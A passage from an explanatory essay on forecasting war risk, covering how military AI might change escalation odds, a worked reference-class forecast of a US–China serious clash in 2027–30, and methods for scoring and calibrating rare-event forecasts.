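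This is mildly reassuring about junior officers. But the cadets were volunteers answering a survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake, and identifying a target is very different from deciding whether to start a war. Politicians, who don't get West Point's training, usually make that decision. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, leaders may give AI more weight as it improves, and check it less.

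More deference wouldn't always mean more escalation. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, for example, would probably not have shot down the Iranian airliner if they had trusted their combat system.

### AI in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest recent case of a military using AI in combat. According to Kahn and colleagues, who rely on press reports, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped the United States strike thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an American corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000.

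This is good evidence that AI makes a war faster once it has begun, but very weak evidence on whether AI makes war more likely. To judge that, we would need to compare crises with and without the technology, which we can't do with one war. Leaders may be more willing to start a war if they expect it to be quick and cheap. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, tested a related idea on the Russian public and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a hypothetical intervention. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the people surveyed don't decide whether Russia goes to war.

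In a 1997 paper on wars between major powers since 1648, the political scientist James Fearon examined the longer record of technologies that helped attackers. He found little support for the common belief that wars are more frequent when attack has the advantage. One possible reason is that a leader who starts a war in such a period can also lose everything quickly. Historians disagree about which periods favoured attack, so the test is rough. Still, a forecaster who thinks AI favours the attacker shouldn't assume that this alone justifies a large multiplier.

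### Reasons to raise the rate, and reasons to lower it

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, describes how AI might lead to war. AI might create new opportunities for aggression by shifting the balance of power, provoke preventive attacks, or make aggression easier. It might also cause unrest that leaders try to deflect by fighting abroad, start a crisis by accident, or give leaders bad advice. The researchers think these are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight limits mistakes.

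"Unlikely" is compatible with a multiplier well above one. If the chance of a major war were 1% and AI doubled it, the war would still be unlikely. The listed restraints also operated in most of the past crises behind the historical rate, so a forecaster who lowered the rate because of them would count them twice. They are still a reason to doubt that AI will raise the rate very much.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives arguments on both sides of whether AI makes nuclear weapons more dangerous, and finds too little evidence so far to settle the question. One danger is that countries that fear losing a very fast conventional war might adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning. Another is that an AI system for detecting missile launches would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there is no large collection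 of real ones. Officers who trusted the system too much might fail to question a false alarm the way Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

But faster detection could also give leaders more time to think, making a panicked response to a false warning less likely. Horowitz points out that militaries want their systems to work and want full control of their most destructive weapons, so they have strong reasons not to automate those weapons carelessly. He expects the countries most confident that their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to take the fewest risks with AI. If he is right, the multiplier should be higher for a state with a small, vulnerable arsenal than for the United States. The multiplier should also change over time, because people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and sometimes too little later.

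The number of published warnings is a poor guide to how much AI changes the rate of escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* observes that most writing on AI and war focuses on risks and ethics, including sudden "flash wars", more than on the bargaining advantages that better information could bring.

Diplomacy might also reduce the risk. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents. Horowitz had suggested a similar agreement on autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement. Such a channel could help most when an AI system does something nobody ordered and the other side has to decide whether to believe it was unintended. It would work only if officials used it promptly and trusted what they heard. Multiplying the odds that an incident becomes a crisis by 0.8 to 1 seems reasonable, but this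 range is a guess.

### Combining the multipliers without double counting

The ranges below are illustrative judgments about the odds that a crisis becomes a war. They leave out the incident channel because it acts before there is a crisis.

| Mechanism | Main evidence | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Faster military operations | Reports from the Iran war, with no comparison cases | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Machine advice to leaders | Wargames and the West Point study | 0.8 to 1.4 |
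| Better warning and intelligence | Argument only | 0.7 to 1.1 |

Multiplying the three lowest values together gives 0.5, and multiplying the three highest gives 2.3. That range is too wide unless the forecaster expects to be wrong in the same direction about all three. If the errors are independent, the forecaster can take logarithms, add the midpoints, and combine the half-widths by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a range of 0.7 to 1.7, with a central value of about 1.1. Applying this adjustment to the 17% of crises that become wars gives a forecast of 18%, with a range of 12% to 26%. On these numbers, adjusting for AI barely changes the central forecast but makes it much less certain.

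Counting one mechanism several times inflates the forecast. For example, faster targeting, shorter decision times and less opportunity to check a warning largely describe the same thing. A single multiplier of 1.5 for all three would raise the 17% to 23.5%. A separate multiplier of 1.5 for each would give a combined multiplier of 3.4 and raise the 17% to 41%.

Double counting can also come from the base rate. A rate that includes the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran already reflects some military use of AI, so it needs a smaller adjustment than one that stops in 2010. Similarly, if a forecaster chose preventive attacks as the reference class because a state fears its rival's AI lead, they shouldn't then raise the rate for the same fear.

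### The objection that AI is unprecedented

Some people would reject any use of historical rates, because no earlier military technology could give advice, make plans and act on them, and because AI might eventually automate scientific research, so that the balance of power could change in months instead of decades. On this view, the crises of the last 80 years happened in a different kind of world, and their frequency is no guide to the future. Lindsay (2023) makes a milder version of this argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He thinks people debating military AI tend to imagine "the weapons of tomorrow in the wars of today", when the politics of war might change as well.

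The best argument for still using historical rates is that governments still decide whether to fight. A president with an AI adviser still has to think about retaliation, casualties, allies and staying in office, as did the leaders whose decisions produced those rates. Aircraft and nuclear weapons also looked unprecedented and transformed how states fight, yet Clauset found no clear change in the likelihood of large wars.

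We also can't infer from the claim that AI is unprecedented whether the risk should go up or down. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that, from a very detached outside view, a tenfold fall in the risk of nuclear war might be as likely as a tenfold rise, though the essay's own forecast is that the risk will rise. If the historical rate is 1%, dividing the odds by ten gives 0.1% and multiplying them by ten gives 9.2%. The average of the two is 4.6%, well above the original 1%. Someone who takes the objection seriously should therefore widen their range and raise their average forecast, but they will still need the 1% to calculate both.

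The reply fails if governments stop making the decision, for example if autonomous weapons start a serious battle on their own. It also fails if the old reasons for restraint disappear. The essay describes several ways they could. AI might make it possible to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. One state might be about to overtake all the others and be unable to promise convincingly that it wouldn't dominate them. A dictator might no longer need other people's support to stay in power, and so have less reason to avoid an unpopular war. Or the technology might change so quickly that leaders badly misunderstand their own position.

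A forecaster can allow for this by separately estimating the chance that the old restraints on war fail. Suppose that chance is 5%, and the chance of war over five years is 2% if the restraints hold and 20% if they fail. The forecast is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. About a third of that comes from the case in which the restraints fail, and no historical rate supports either the 5% or the 20%.

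## A worked forecast from several reference classes

Will American and Chinese forces fight a serious clash between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, with AI-enabled systems in use on at least one side? "Serious clash" has its ICB meaning, a level of violence above a minor clash, and a full-scale war would also count. A forecasting site would also need to set a minimum number of deaths. "In use" means that an AI system selects targets, controls a weapon or vehicle, or issues warnings. The system doesn't have to cause the clash, and nobody has to confirm its use publicly.

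Each input to the forecast is published (taken directly from a named source), counted (found by applying a rule to known events) or assumed (a judgment that another forecaster could reasonably change). The calculation gives just under 5%, and most of the uncertainty in it is unrelated to AI.

### Counting the crises

The number of crises between the United States and China depends heavily on who counts them. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists nine since 1949: the Korean and Vietnam Wars, the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954, 1958, 1995 and 1996, the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001, and the "October Surprise" of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the presidential election. Five of the nine came after the Cold War, or four if 1995 and 1996 were a single crisis. Elsewhere the paper adds a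 dispute over referendums in Taiwan in 2007–08 and the near-collision of Chinese ships with the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in 2009, which raises the post-Cold War count from five to seven. A 2019 report by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) gives only three examples, from 1996, 1999 and 2001.

Stricter definitions leave very few crises. Swaine, in *Understanding the Historical Record*, treats 1995–96 as a full crisis but 1999 and 2001 as near crises, in which the two sides had a conflict of interest and little time but no realistic prospect of fighting. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, also class Hainan as a near crisis and do not list the embassy bombing. Swaine notes that many American officials thought even 1995–96 was something less than a crisis, and *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000) describes it as the closest the two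 countries had come to a crisis since the early 1960s, which implies that it fell just short of one. So a forecaster could defend any count from zero to seven.

The best count covers the same kind of event as the escalation rate it will be multiplied by. Rao's percentages come from ICB crises, in which leaders see a heightened probability of military hostilities. Near crises lack that feature, so applying Rao's percentages to them would inflate the forecast. Near crises also have no usable escalation rate of their own, because Iakhnis and James's dataset contains only those that never became crises.

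Under the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project's rules, an event can count as a crisis even if only one side sees the danger. The project describes research that found 109 "one-sided" crises between 1918 and 1994, in which the adversary did not think it was in a crisis. By that standard 1995–96 counts, and 2020 probably does too, since Chinese leaders feared an attack. August 2022 is a harder case. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited the island, but it isn't clear that either Washington or Beijing expected to fight the other, so the main count excludes it.

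Treating 1995 and 1996 as one crisis is also a judgment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Foreign Policy Crises, 1989–2019* describes such decisions as subjective and sometimes splits a long crisis when a new event forced an urgent rethink of American policy. The missile tests of 1995 and 1996 belonged to one continuous quarrel over Taiwan's president, so they count as one crisis. That gives 2 crises in the 37 years from 1990 to 2026.

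### From two crises to a yearly rate

The obvious estimate is 2 divided by 37, or 0.054 crises a year. With so few events, it is better to use

yearly rate = (*k* + 0.5) ÷ *T*

where *k* is the number of crises and *T* the number of years. This gives 2.5 ÷ 37, or 0.068 a year.

The extra half comes from a rule of the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Before looking at the record, the forecaster weights every possible rate in proportion to 1 ÷ √rate, which favours low rates without excluding high ones. If crises arrive independently and at a constant rate, updating those weights on *k* crises in *T* years gives an average rate of (*k* + 0.5) ÷ *T*. The extra half raises the estimate by a quarter for a pair of states with two crises, but would make almost no difference if they had had 50.

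With no crises in 37 years, the estimate comes entirely from the half event that the formula adds. The result is 0.5 ÷ 37, or 0.014 a year, equivalent to one crisis every 74 years. Without the added half, the estimate would be zero, implying that a crisis is impossible. The 0.014 reflects the rule more than the evidence, since 37 years without a crisis are compatible with much higher rates. As an approximation, *T* years without an event rule out, with 95% confidence, any yearly rate above 3 ÷ *T*, which here is 0.081. Some forecasters add a whole event instead of a half. This doubles the estimate when there have been no crises, but with two it only raises the rate from 0.068 to 0.081.

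Two crises are also too few to estimate the yearly rate precisely. Under the Jeffreys rule, its 95% range is 0.011 to 0.17, even if the count of two is correct.

### From a yearly rate to four years

The chance of at least one crisis in *t* years is

1 − exp(−rate × *t*)

where exp(−rate × *t*) is the chance of getting through all *t* years without one. For four years at 0.068 a year, the answer is 23.7%. Simply multiplying 0.068 by 4 would give 27%, because it counts the possibility of a second crisis as if it were extra probability of having a first. Over 20 years the same shortcut would give 135%.

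| Crises counted since 1990 | Yearly rate | Chance of at least one in 2027–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.041 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.068 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.122 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.203 | 56% |

Strictly, the forecaster should average over all the rates consistent with two crises instead of using the single best estimate. Averaging gives 22.6%, so the simpler formula introduces little error.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a constant rate. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that the number of international conflicts worldwide doubled from four in 2024 to eight in 2025. A one-year change in such small numbers could be chance, and it is weak evidence about any one pair of states. But the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials current to August 2026, also describes the risk of a severe crisis between the United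 States and China as growing. If the rate for 2027–30 were double the historical one, the chance of a crisis would be 42% instead of 24%.

### From a crisis to a serious clash

Rao found that 19% of crises that began with a non-violent military move reached serious clashes or war. Multiplying 23.7% by 19% gives 4.5%.

The 19% could be too low, because nobody knows how the next crisis will begin. The 1995 crisis began with a political act, a visa for Taiwan's president, and the rate for crises that begin with political acts is 23%. If the next one begins with shooting, the rate is 61%.

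It could also be too high. Rao's figures describe the violence in a crisis as a whole, whoever did the fighting. In 1958 Chinese and Taiwanese forces fought over the islands just off the Chinese coast, while American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys and stayed out of the fighting. That crisis was violent, but it would resolve this question "no". In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 70% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2050, and 49% for a conflict between China and the United States. If one person held both views, that person would expect at least three in ten of the Taiwan conflicts to happen without fighting on that scale between Americans and Chinese. (Different people answered the two questions, so this is only suggestive.)

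These two errors push in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger, so the forecast stays at 19%. The history of this pair gives a rough check. The Quincy Institute says that two of the pair's nine crises, Korea and Vietnam, led to direct conflict, or 22%. But it also says that the United States averted a direct conflict with China in Vietnam. Counting only Korea gives one in nine, or 11%.

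### Adding distraction and AI

A distraction ratio compares years when the United States is at war elsewhere with years when it isn't. The crisis rate already mixes the two. Counting the Gulf War, Kosovo, every year from 2001 to 2021 and the Iran war, the United States was at war in 24 of the 37 years, or 65%. So the forecaster needs to correct only for the *difference* between the past and the forecast period:

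distraction factor = [1 + *f*(*R* − 1)] ÷ [1 + *h*(*R* − 1)]

Here *R* is the distraction ratio, *h* is the share of past years with an American war, and *f* is the share expected in 2027–30. Kim and James's counts for states dissatisfied with the American-led order gave a ratio of 1.06, which makes the factor 1.02 if the United States is at war for all four years and 0.96 if it is at peace throughout. Both are close enough to 1 to leave the forecast unchanged. With a ratio of 2, the figure for targets in civil wars, the factor would range from 0.61 to 1.21.

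The AI multiplier is 1.1, near the middle of the illustrative range of 0.7 to 1.7 worked out earlier. The Quincy Institute also expects AI both to help and to hinder crisis management. A probability of 19% corresponds to odds of 0.235, and multiplying by 1.1 gives odds of 0.258, or a probability of 20.5%.

The last number to estimate is the chance that at least one side would be using AI. American commanders reportedly used AI to help find targets in the Iran war, so 95% seems reasonable, though it is an assumption.

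| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Crises, 1990–2026 | 2 in 37 years | Counted |
| Allowance for few events | 0.5 | Assumed (Jeffreys rule) |
| Share of crises reaching serious clashes | 19% | Published (Rao) |
| Distraction factor | 1 | Assumed, using counted war years |
| AI multiplier on the odds of escalation | 1.1 | Assumed |
| Chance that AI is in use | 95% | Assumed |

The result is 0.237 × 0.95 × 0.205, or 4.6%.

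AI is responsible for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 4.6%, because the same calculation would give 4.3% if AI were in use but had no effect on escalation. The rest is the chance of a clash that would have happened anyway, between armies that happen to use AI. Reporting 4.6% as the risk of AI starting a fight between the two countries would exaggerate that risk more than tenfold.

### Two more reference classes

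The first estimate relies on a rate of crises and a rate of escalation, either of which could be wrong. A second approach skips the crisis step and counts serious clashes between the two countries directly. The Korean War is the only clear case since 1950. One clash in 77 years gives a yearly rate of 1.5 ÷ 77, or 0.019, and a 7.5% chance over four years. The same adjustments for AI raise this to 7.8%.

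Vietnam is again difficult to classify. Chinese anti-aircraft crews in North Vietnam fired on American aircraft in the 1960s, so a forecaster could count the war as a second clash. The four-year chance before the AI adjustment would then be 12%.

This class is weak because its only clear case comes from 1950, when China had no nuclear weapons. A third class therefore covers pairs of nuclear-armed rivals since 1990. The United States contributes 37 years with Russia and another 37 with China. India has been openly nuclear-armed since its 1998 tests, so its rivalries with Pakistan and China add 29 years each. The United States and North Korea add 21 years since the North's first test in 2006. The total is 153 years of observation.

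Three serious clashes occurred in those years: the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999, the fight between Indian and Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley in 2020, and four days of strikes between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The formula gives 3.5 ÷ 153, or about 2.3% per year, which comes to 8.7% over four years.

But all three clashes grew out of disputes along a land border, and the United States and China don't share one. Keeping only the pairs without a land border leaves 95 years and no clashes. The rate is then 0.5 ÷ 95, and the four-year chance falls from 8.7% to 2.1%.

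The narrower class is probably the better one for this question, and researchers, including Gleditsch and colleagues, already treated borders as important. But the restriction came after looking at the cases, a common source of forecasting error, and the possibility of hindsight is a reason not to give the narrower class too much weight. After the AI adjustments, it gives a forecast of 2.2%.

### Choosing the weights

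The three estimates are 4.6%, 7.8% and 2.2%. Beck suggests comparing and combining the results from several reference classes, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each one. That depends on how similar the class is to the present case, how much data it has and how clearly it is defined, and the class that is best on one of these is often not the best on the others.

| Reference class | Similarity | Data | Clarity | Weight |
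|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China crises since 1990 | High | 2 crises, but many more cases behind the 19% | Poor, with published counts from 0 to 7 | 50% |
| US–China clashes since 1950 | Same states, very different conditions | 1 clash in 77 years | Good, except for Vietnam | 20% |
| Nuclear-armed rivals without a land border since 1990 | Fairly high | No clashes in 95 years | Good, but chosen partly with hindsight | 30% |

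These weights are assumptions. No formula converts "fairly high" similarity into 30%, although some of the judgments could rest on better evidence. To test how clearly a class is defined, a forecaster could have two people apply its counting rule separately and see how often they agree. Iakhnis and James did this when they built their dataset, and their researchers agreed in more than 85% of cases before discussing them. A class on which two careful people agree only half the time should get less weight, even if it looks highly relevant.

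To combine the estimates, convert each probability to odds and take the weighted average:

0.5 × 0.0484 + 0.2 × 0.0843 + 0.3 × 0.0222 = 0.0477

Odds of 0.0477 are a probability of 4.6%. This matches the first class by coincidence, because the second class raises the average about as much as the third lowers it.

Averaging the probabilities directly would give 4.5%, so the choice hardly matters for rare events. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 4.1%. That method weights the lowest estimate more heavily and suits a forecaster who thinks in multiples, treating 2% and 8% as equally far from 4%.

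The forecaster should set the weights before calculating the three estimates, because someone who has seen the estimates may adjust the weights until the answer looks right. All three classes include the relationship between the United States and China since 1990, so close agreement among the estimates would have been weaker confirmation than agreement among estimates from three separate sets of cases.

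### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time in the first class, which has the most steps, and keeps the other inputs fixed. The starting point is 4.6%.

| Input | Low value | High value | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises counted since 1990 | 0 | 4 | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Share of crises reaching serious clashes | 10% | 42% | 2.5% to 10.0% |
| AI multiplier | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.2% to 6.4% |
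| Distraction factor | 0.61 | 1.21 | 2.9% to 5.4% |
| Chance that AI is in use | 80% | 100% | 3.9% to 4.9% |

The low value for escalation assumes that American and Chinese forces do the fighting in about half of the violent crises. The high value is the share for all crises since 1945, whatever triggered them.

The forecast depends most on the count of crises and the escalation rate. Moving both from their low to their high values, with everything else fixed, raises the forecast from 0.5% to 16%. Varying the AI multiplier across its whole range has about the same effect as going from one crisis fewer, which gives 2.9% if 2020 wasn't really a crisis, to one more, which gives 6.1% if August 2022 was one. Researching what Chinese leaders believed in October 2020 would therefore be more useful than refining the AI multiplier.

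Changing the weights moves the forecast over a narrower range than the combined uncertainty in the count and the escalation rate does. Equal weights would give 4.9% instead of 4.6%, and relying entirely on one class would give between 2.2% and 7.8%, depending on the class.

### Comparing the result with public forecasts

No public forecast covers quite the same question, so the comparison requires two corrections. The first removes the condition that AI is in use, which raises the combined estimate slightly, to 4.8%. The second converts each published forecast to a four-year period by assuming that the risk is constant over time.

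The best-known comparison is *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*, posted on Metaculus by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021), which had 575 forecasters in November 2025. A question listed beside it had a forecast of 2.5% for active warfare between the two countries before 2027. A much broader question, Metaculus' *Before October 1, 2024, will there be an armed forces death in…* (2024), covered any military death in a conflict between China and any of Taiwan, the United States, the Philippines or Japan during a single quarter. The forecast was 0.5%, and the question resolved "no".

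| Question | Published forecast | Equivalent over four years | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 | 15% | 7% | Higher threshold |
| Active US–China warfare before 2027 | 2.5% | 9% | Higher threshold |
| At least 100 deaths in US–China conflict before 2050 | 49% | 11% | Depends heavily on the distant future |
| Military death in a conflict between China and any of four opponents, in one quarter | 0.5% | 8% | One death is enough, and three more opponents |
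| US–China air or maritime incident with military casualties before 2028 (asked in 2022) | 19% | 15% | A fatal accident could count |

The equivalents are rough. Forecasters who gave 0.5% for one quarter could easily have meant 0.1% to 1%, the range shown on the question page, which becomes 2% to 15% over four years. The conversion also spreads the risk evenly, but many analysts of Taiwan expect it to be greatest between 2028 and 2032. If they are right, more of the 15% for 2035 would fall in 2028 to 2030, and the four-year figure would be above 7%.

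Still, the public forecasts are consistently higher than 4.8%, and the gap is larger than it looks because a war is less likely than a serious clash. Someone who gives a war a 7% chance should give a clash a higher one.

Doubling the rate of crises raises the first reference class's estimate from 4.6% to 8.1%, which is close to the public figures. The Metaculus forecasters may therefore expect crises to be about twice as common in the next few years as they have been since 1990, or they may expect the same number of crises but think each is more likely to turn violent.

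Both views are plausible, given how much worse relations are than in the 1990s. But the Metaculus war forecasts date from November 2025, before American intelligence agencies reported that China had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Crowds can also overestimate unlikely events, especially on questions that won't resolve for decades.

Doubling the crisis rate in the first class, with the other two unchanged, would raise the combined forecast from 4.6% to 6.4%. A forecaster who finds the case for the higher rate about half convincing would forecast roughly 5.5%.

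## Testing whether such forecasts are calibrated

The worked forecast gave a chance of just under 5% that American and Chinese forces would fight a serious clash by the end of 2030. If no such clash happens, that won't show that 5% was right, because someone who said 1% or 20% also expected no such clash. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted so that, for example, about one in ten events given a 10% chance happens. We can only judge this over many forecasts, and we may never have enough forecasts of wars between great powers to do so.

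### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score for one forecast is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules. The table gives scores for two possible forecasts of the clash.

| Forecast | Brier, no clash | Brier, clash | Log, no clash | Log, clash |
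|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

If the clash happens, the two forecasts get almost equally bad Brier scores, although one gave the clash 50 times the probability that the other did. The lower forecast's log score is more than twice as bad as the higher one's, and a forecast of exactly zero would get an infinite log score.

Calibration isn't enough for a good score. Someone who gives every pair of rivals the base rate will be well calibrated if the rate holds, but will never identify which pairs are more dangerous. Statisticians therefore split the average Brier score into parts:

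Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates cases where the event happens from the rest. Adjusting a base rate for AI or distraction improves the score only if the adjustment adds more resolution than calibration error.

### Why rare events defeat the test

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of many unrelated events whose true chance is 5%. The table shows how likely we are to notice the error. In each row, we reject the 2% forecast if the number of events that occur reaches a threshold, which we set so that we would reject a correct 2% forecast no more than about 5% of the time.

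| Forecasts of 2% | Events expected if 2% is right | Events expected if 5% is right | Reject 2% at | Chance of detecting the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 events | 24% |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 5 events | 56% |
| 200 | 4 | 10 | 8 events | 79% |

It takes about 200 resolved forecasts to have a good chance of telling a 2% probability from a 5% one. With a four-year question about one pair of states, collecting them would take 800 years. Asking about many pairs at once is faster, but their outcomes aren't independent. One large war could resolve a dozen questions "yes" together, so 200 questions about the same decade might provide much less evidence than 200 unrelated ones.

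Smaller differences would take too many forecasts to detect. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 1,400 forecasts. The AI adjustment in the worked forecast raised the probability from 4.3% to 4.6%, and confirming a difference of that size would take more than 20,000.

Average scores have the same problem. If the true chance is 5%, a forecaster who always says 5% can expect an average Brier score of 0.0475, and one who always says 2% can expect 0.0484. One extra event among a few hundred forecasts would hide that gap.

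### Forecasts over 25 years

The best long-range test comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each listed country would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions, for cases including Russia–Ukraine and China–Taiwan. The researchers could not score the last forecasts until 2022.

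They compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that always gave the base rate. The second rule had an unfair advantage because it used the frequencies that later occurred, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. These are the average Brier scores across all three horizons.

| | Nuclear proliferation | Border change or secession |
|---|---|---|
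| Always predict no change | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always predict the base rate | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Experts | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Both groups beat the base rate in both subjects, which is encouraging for anyone who adjusts a base rate by judgment. Experts on proliferation did best, mainly because of better resolution. They gave an average 25-year probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did go nuclear, and 9% to the others. Experts on borders and civil wars did no better than other forecasters. A military attack probably has more in common with a border change than with a nuclear programme, which takes years and leaves physical evidence. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that expertise in conflict will help much.

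The results are less encouraging for very rare events. Only 2% of the proliferation questions resolved "yes" within five years. At that horizon, the experts and the base rate both scored 0.02, and the non-experts did slightly worse, at 0.03.

The study also can't be used to check whether people are calibrated between 0% and 5%, because forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round to zero if zero was closer. A forecast of 2% therefore became 0%, and zeros made up 65% of all answers. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, along with small samples (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997) and a rushed schedule that allowed about a minute per country. The proliferation results also depend on just three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

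The forecasts of nuclear war show that a good record can depend heavily on one event. In 1997, proliferation experts gave an average 5% chance of nuclear use in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No such use occurred, so the experts scored better. If it had, they would have had worse scores than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 and a log score of 3.21 against 2.63. Tetlock and colleagues recommend log scoring for catastrophes because it penalizes forecasters more heavily for dismissing them. But log scoring can't establish which group was right in 1997. They point out that the true yearly risk could have been 5%, and the world got lucky, or it could have been a billion times smaller.

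### Disagreement about nuclear escalation

When nobody can measure forecasters' accuracy, disagreement among them still shows that some must be wrong. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three 2024 workshops on American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included skilled forecasters, nuclear experts and country specialists. Each workshop considered four fictional crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each level of escalation to the next. After the initial deaths, the levels were, in order, 100 further deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use and a nuclear attack on a US state.

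For one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last level, a nuclear attack on a US state, differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the expected wait for such an attack would be about 11 seconds under one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under another's.

Some of the variation among forecasts comes from multiplying many conditional probabilities, which makes the results vary much more than the estimates for each step. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for the whole path, while someone who gives each step a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion, even though their estimates for each step differ only tenfold.

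The participants also disagreed about how escalation would happen. On average, they gave the route they thought most likely a 70–75% chance of being the one that led to the last level, if the crisis got that far. But in every scenario, they chose between five and eight different routes as the most likely. Area of expertise didn't predict who gave high or low estimates.

The Carnegie Endowment advises forecasters to state their uncertainty prominently and to give nuclear probabilities to one significant figure, or perhaps only to the nearest power of ten. By that standard, the worked forecast of a conventional clash should also be rounded, from 4.6% to about 5%. The Endowment also advises decision-makers to ask for the range of individual estimates behind any consensus and which route to escalation their advisers have in mind. Two advisers who both say 10% may be worried about different routes.

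These workshop forecasts cannot be checked against outcomes, because the crises were fictional. Real conditional forecasts often cannot be checked either, because the condition is never met. The Carnegie paper cites Bob Woodward's account of an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022, which gave a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew those troops in November, so there is no outcome to compare with the estimate.

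### Detecting wars and avoiding false alarms

Statistical models can make enough forecasts to score, because they cover every country every week. Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, built one from old newspapers. *Saving Human Lives* (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014) describes how a computer searched Google's newspaper archive, week by week from 1902 to 2011, for articles that mentioned any of 167 countries together with words such as "crisis", "clash" or "antagonism". The number of such articles tended to rise well before wars began.

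Using only information available at the time, the model could predict the start of a war within the next few months with "up to 85% confidence". It also had a better Brier score than existing methods, and gave useful warning more than a year before wars between states. The 85% is the top of a range, so it isn't the chance that a typical warning comes true.

An earlier conference abstract by Chadefaux gives figures that are easier to interpret. The model forecast over 70% of large wars and gave false alarms in 16% of observations. That sounds like a system whose warnings are usually right, but if wars are rare, most of its warnings will be wrong. Suppose a war follows 1% of observations, and the 16% refers to the peaceful ones. Out of 10,000 observations:

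| | War follows | No war follows |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 70 | 1,584 |
| No warning | 30 | 8,316 |

Only 70 of 1,654 warnings, or about 4%, would come before a war. The system would still be useful, because a warning raises the estimated chance of war from 1% to 4%. But a government that mobilised its army after every warning would do so needlessly about 96% of the time, and mobilising might itself start a war.

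Writers sometimes confuse the two kinds of false-alarm rate. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes a model that detects almost 90% of civil-war outbreaks at a false positive rate of 20%, and defines that rate as the share of warnings not followed by an outbreak. By that definition, 80% of the model's warnings would be correct. But in the kind of curve the article uses, the false positive rate normally means the share of peaceful cases that set off a warning. By that definition, and with the same 1% base rate, only about 4% of the warnings would be correct.

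### Prediction markets on war

On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. Rao explains that these markets are appealing because traders lose money when they are wrong, whereas a pundit can say that war is "likely" and later deny having meant anything specific. Market prices also update within minutes and give a probability for events that official forecasters describe only in words.

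Monthly trading across all prediction markets rose from under $100 million at the start of 2024 to over $13 billion by the end of 2025, according to CBS figures repeated in JNS's *Polymarket leads to whole new category of insider trading*. By May 2026, people had bet more than $1 billion that year on military decisions and outcomes, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026).

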